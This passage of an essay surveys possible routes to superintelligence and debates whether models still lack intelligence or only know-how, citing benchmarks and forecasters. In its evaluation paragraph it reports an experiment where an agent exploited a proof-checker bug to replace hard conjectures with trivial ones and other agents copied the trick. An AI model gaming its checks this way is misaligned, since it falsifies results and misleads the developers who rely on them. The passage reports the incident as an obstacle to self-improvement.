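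| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | How much ability each increase adds |
| New methods | Researchers find better ways to build or train AI | Breakthroughs are almost impossible to predict |
| Many agents | Large groups of human-level AIs divide up work, as a company does | Nobody understands well how a group's abilities emerge |
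| Self-improvement | AI helps to build better AI, which helps even more | There is no precedent, so progress could explode or fizzle out |

**Scaling** has the longest record. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing power. These multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth a year. At that rate, the total would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. Money, energy or chips could run out first, and so could good training text, perhaps before 2030. Models can generate new training data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, but they can also get worse if trained carelessly on their own output.

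**New methods** may be necessary because current models don't keep learning after training. They may also face an "abstraction barrier" hypothesized by Alexander Lerchner. They learn from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That seems right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either, so the example doesn't show that models are worse than people at forming concepts.

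Many agents could get around this barrier even if none of them were smarter than a person. A company could run millions of copies that almost instantly share what they learn. But human groups benefit from members with different skills, so it isn't clear how much identical copies would gain from working together. One persuasive error could also spread through all of them.

**Self-improvement** could be the fastest route. Suppose AI's ability doubles in a year and each further doubling takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so there would be infinitely many within two years. But something would slow the process down long before then, such as research getting harder, as it tends to do. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If computing power grows tenfold a year, though, a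 company could run 18 times as many automated researchers after about 15 months.

Evaluation could be a more serious obstacle, because a self-improving AI needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If developers had rewarded the resulting scores in training, the agents would have become better at cheating instead of mathematics.

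Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose, whichever route it takes. The AI Futures forecast of 2027 assumes that they won't.

### Is intelligence still the obstacle?

Alexandr Wang of Meta thinks AI already has the intelligence it needs. He cites OpenAI's model o3, which in December 2024 began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. He says these problems demand far more intellectual ability than most engineers or business people need day to day. Yet o3 couldn't do their jobs, so he infers that it lacked practical knowledge and context. Developers spent two years filling those gaps, and models became very good at coding and cybersecurity.

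Wang expects the same to happen after the Riemann hypothesis, on a larger scale. In *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he calls the hypothesis possibly the most intellectually demanding problem ever devised. He considers AI research much easier, so he expects models to automate it. He says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

This assumes that intellectual problems lie on roughly one scale of difficulty, so that whoever can solve the hardest can solve the rest once they know the field. The assumption is safer for people than for models, whose abilities are much more uneven. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. One plausible reason is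 that a computer can grade proofs and programs during training but can't grade a wedding plan in the same way.

The best evidence for Wang's view is the speed-up at Anthropic, because AI research involves choosing experiments and interpreting messy results as well as writing code. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that public models are getting better at the skills this research needs. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training language models, expects AI to start automating AI research, as it has done with mathematics. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he predicts much faster progress within a year or two.

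*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, gives the best evidence for the other side. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to score them. He says OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show that, in real work, it can handle only much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is a problem for the Anthropic estimate too, since METR's doubling refers to progress on an index that combines benchmark scores. But Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, so both findings could be true, each of a different company.

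ASI-Bench, a test made up of 60 research projects from 11 sciences, is more directly relevant to know-how. It gives models different amounts of help. Turing Post reports that scores fell sharply when models had the name of the method but no written procedure to follow. Removing the name as well made little further difference.

This may be the know-how Wang means, and developers can supply it if it consists of procedures that someone could write down. But a large part of what a good scientist does is work out procedures for new problems, which requires analysis and judgement. If the models lack that ability, their weakness is in reasoning, even if it is called a lack of know-how. The agents that failed at open-ended AI research showed a similar weakness in judgement.

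Theoretical physics may soon provide better evidence. In November, physicists working with Astra proposed a new approach to quantum gravity and a way to define the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes both as proposals and says people still choose the problems and the initial strategies. If other physicists confirm them, the results will show that the ability extends beyond problems with a Lean certificate, though only to a neighbouring field that is also highly mathematical. Biology and medicine would be a stronger test, but experiments there will produce evidence more slowly.
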